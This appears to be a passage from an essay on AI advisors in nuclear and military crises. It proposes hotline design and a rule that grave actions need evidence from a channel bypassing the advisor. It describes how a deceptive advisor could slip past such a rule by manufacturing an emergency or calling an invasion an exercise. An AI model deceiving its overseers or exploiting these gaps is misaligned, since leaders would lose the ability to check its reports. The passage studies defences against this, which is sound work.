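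The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* proposes adding a new hotline, CATALINK, to the existing ones. It would have as few components as possible so that every government could verify how it works. That simplicity would also make it easier to keep an AI advisor off the line, but better equipment wouldn't have helped in 1999 or 2023, when the Chinese side chose not to talk. Asking about a particular movement during a call may also reveal how the caller learned of it.

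### Keeping grave actions independent of the advisor

The most direct way to limit what a deceptive advisor could achieve is to forbid any grave action that rests only on material people have seen through the advisor. An invasion, an air strike or a general mobilisation would need supporting evidence from at least one channel that bypassed the advisor, such as a photograph that a human interpreter had read. The rule would apply even if nobody suspected the advisor of lying. Missile warning already requires two kinds of sensor, and this rule would extend a similar principle to intelligence about intentions.

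The rule would sometimes stop a government from acting on the truth. The only warning might be an intercept in a language that only one translator speaks, and that translator may be asleep. An adversary could also attack the separate channel first. Chambers and colleagues expect cyber or physical attacks to degrade warning sensors during a war, which is when the rule would matter most. Governments would be tempted to add an exception for emergencies, but a deceptive advisor could then get around the rule by creating an emergency. It would be safer to allow reversible steps without outside support and to keep enough translators and interpreters on duty that the rule rarely forces a long wait.

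The rule also has a gap, because doing nothing doesn't count as a grave action. If the advisor describes an invasion as an exercise, leaders can accept this without breaking the rule. Closing the gap means requiring support for reassuring claims too. Every morning while the army remains on the border, people could look at the day's photographs and listen to some of its recordings before they read the briefing, whether or not the briefing reports anything new.
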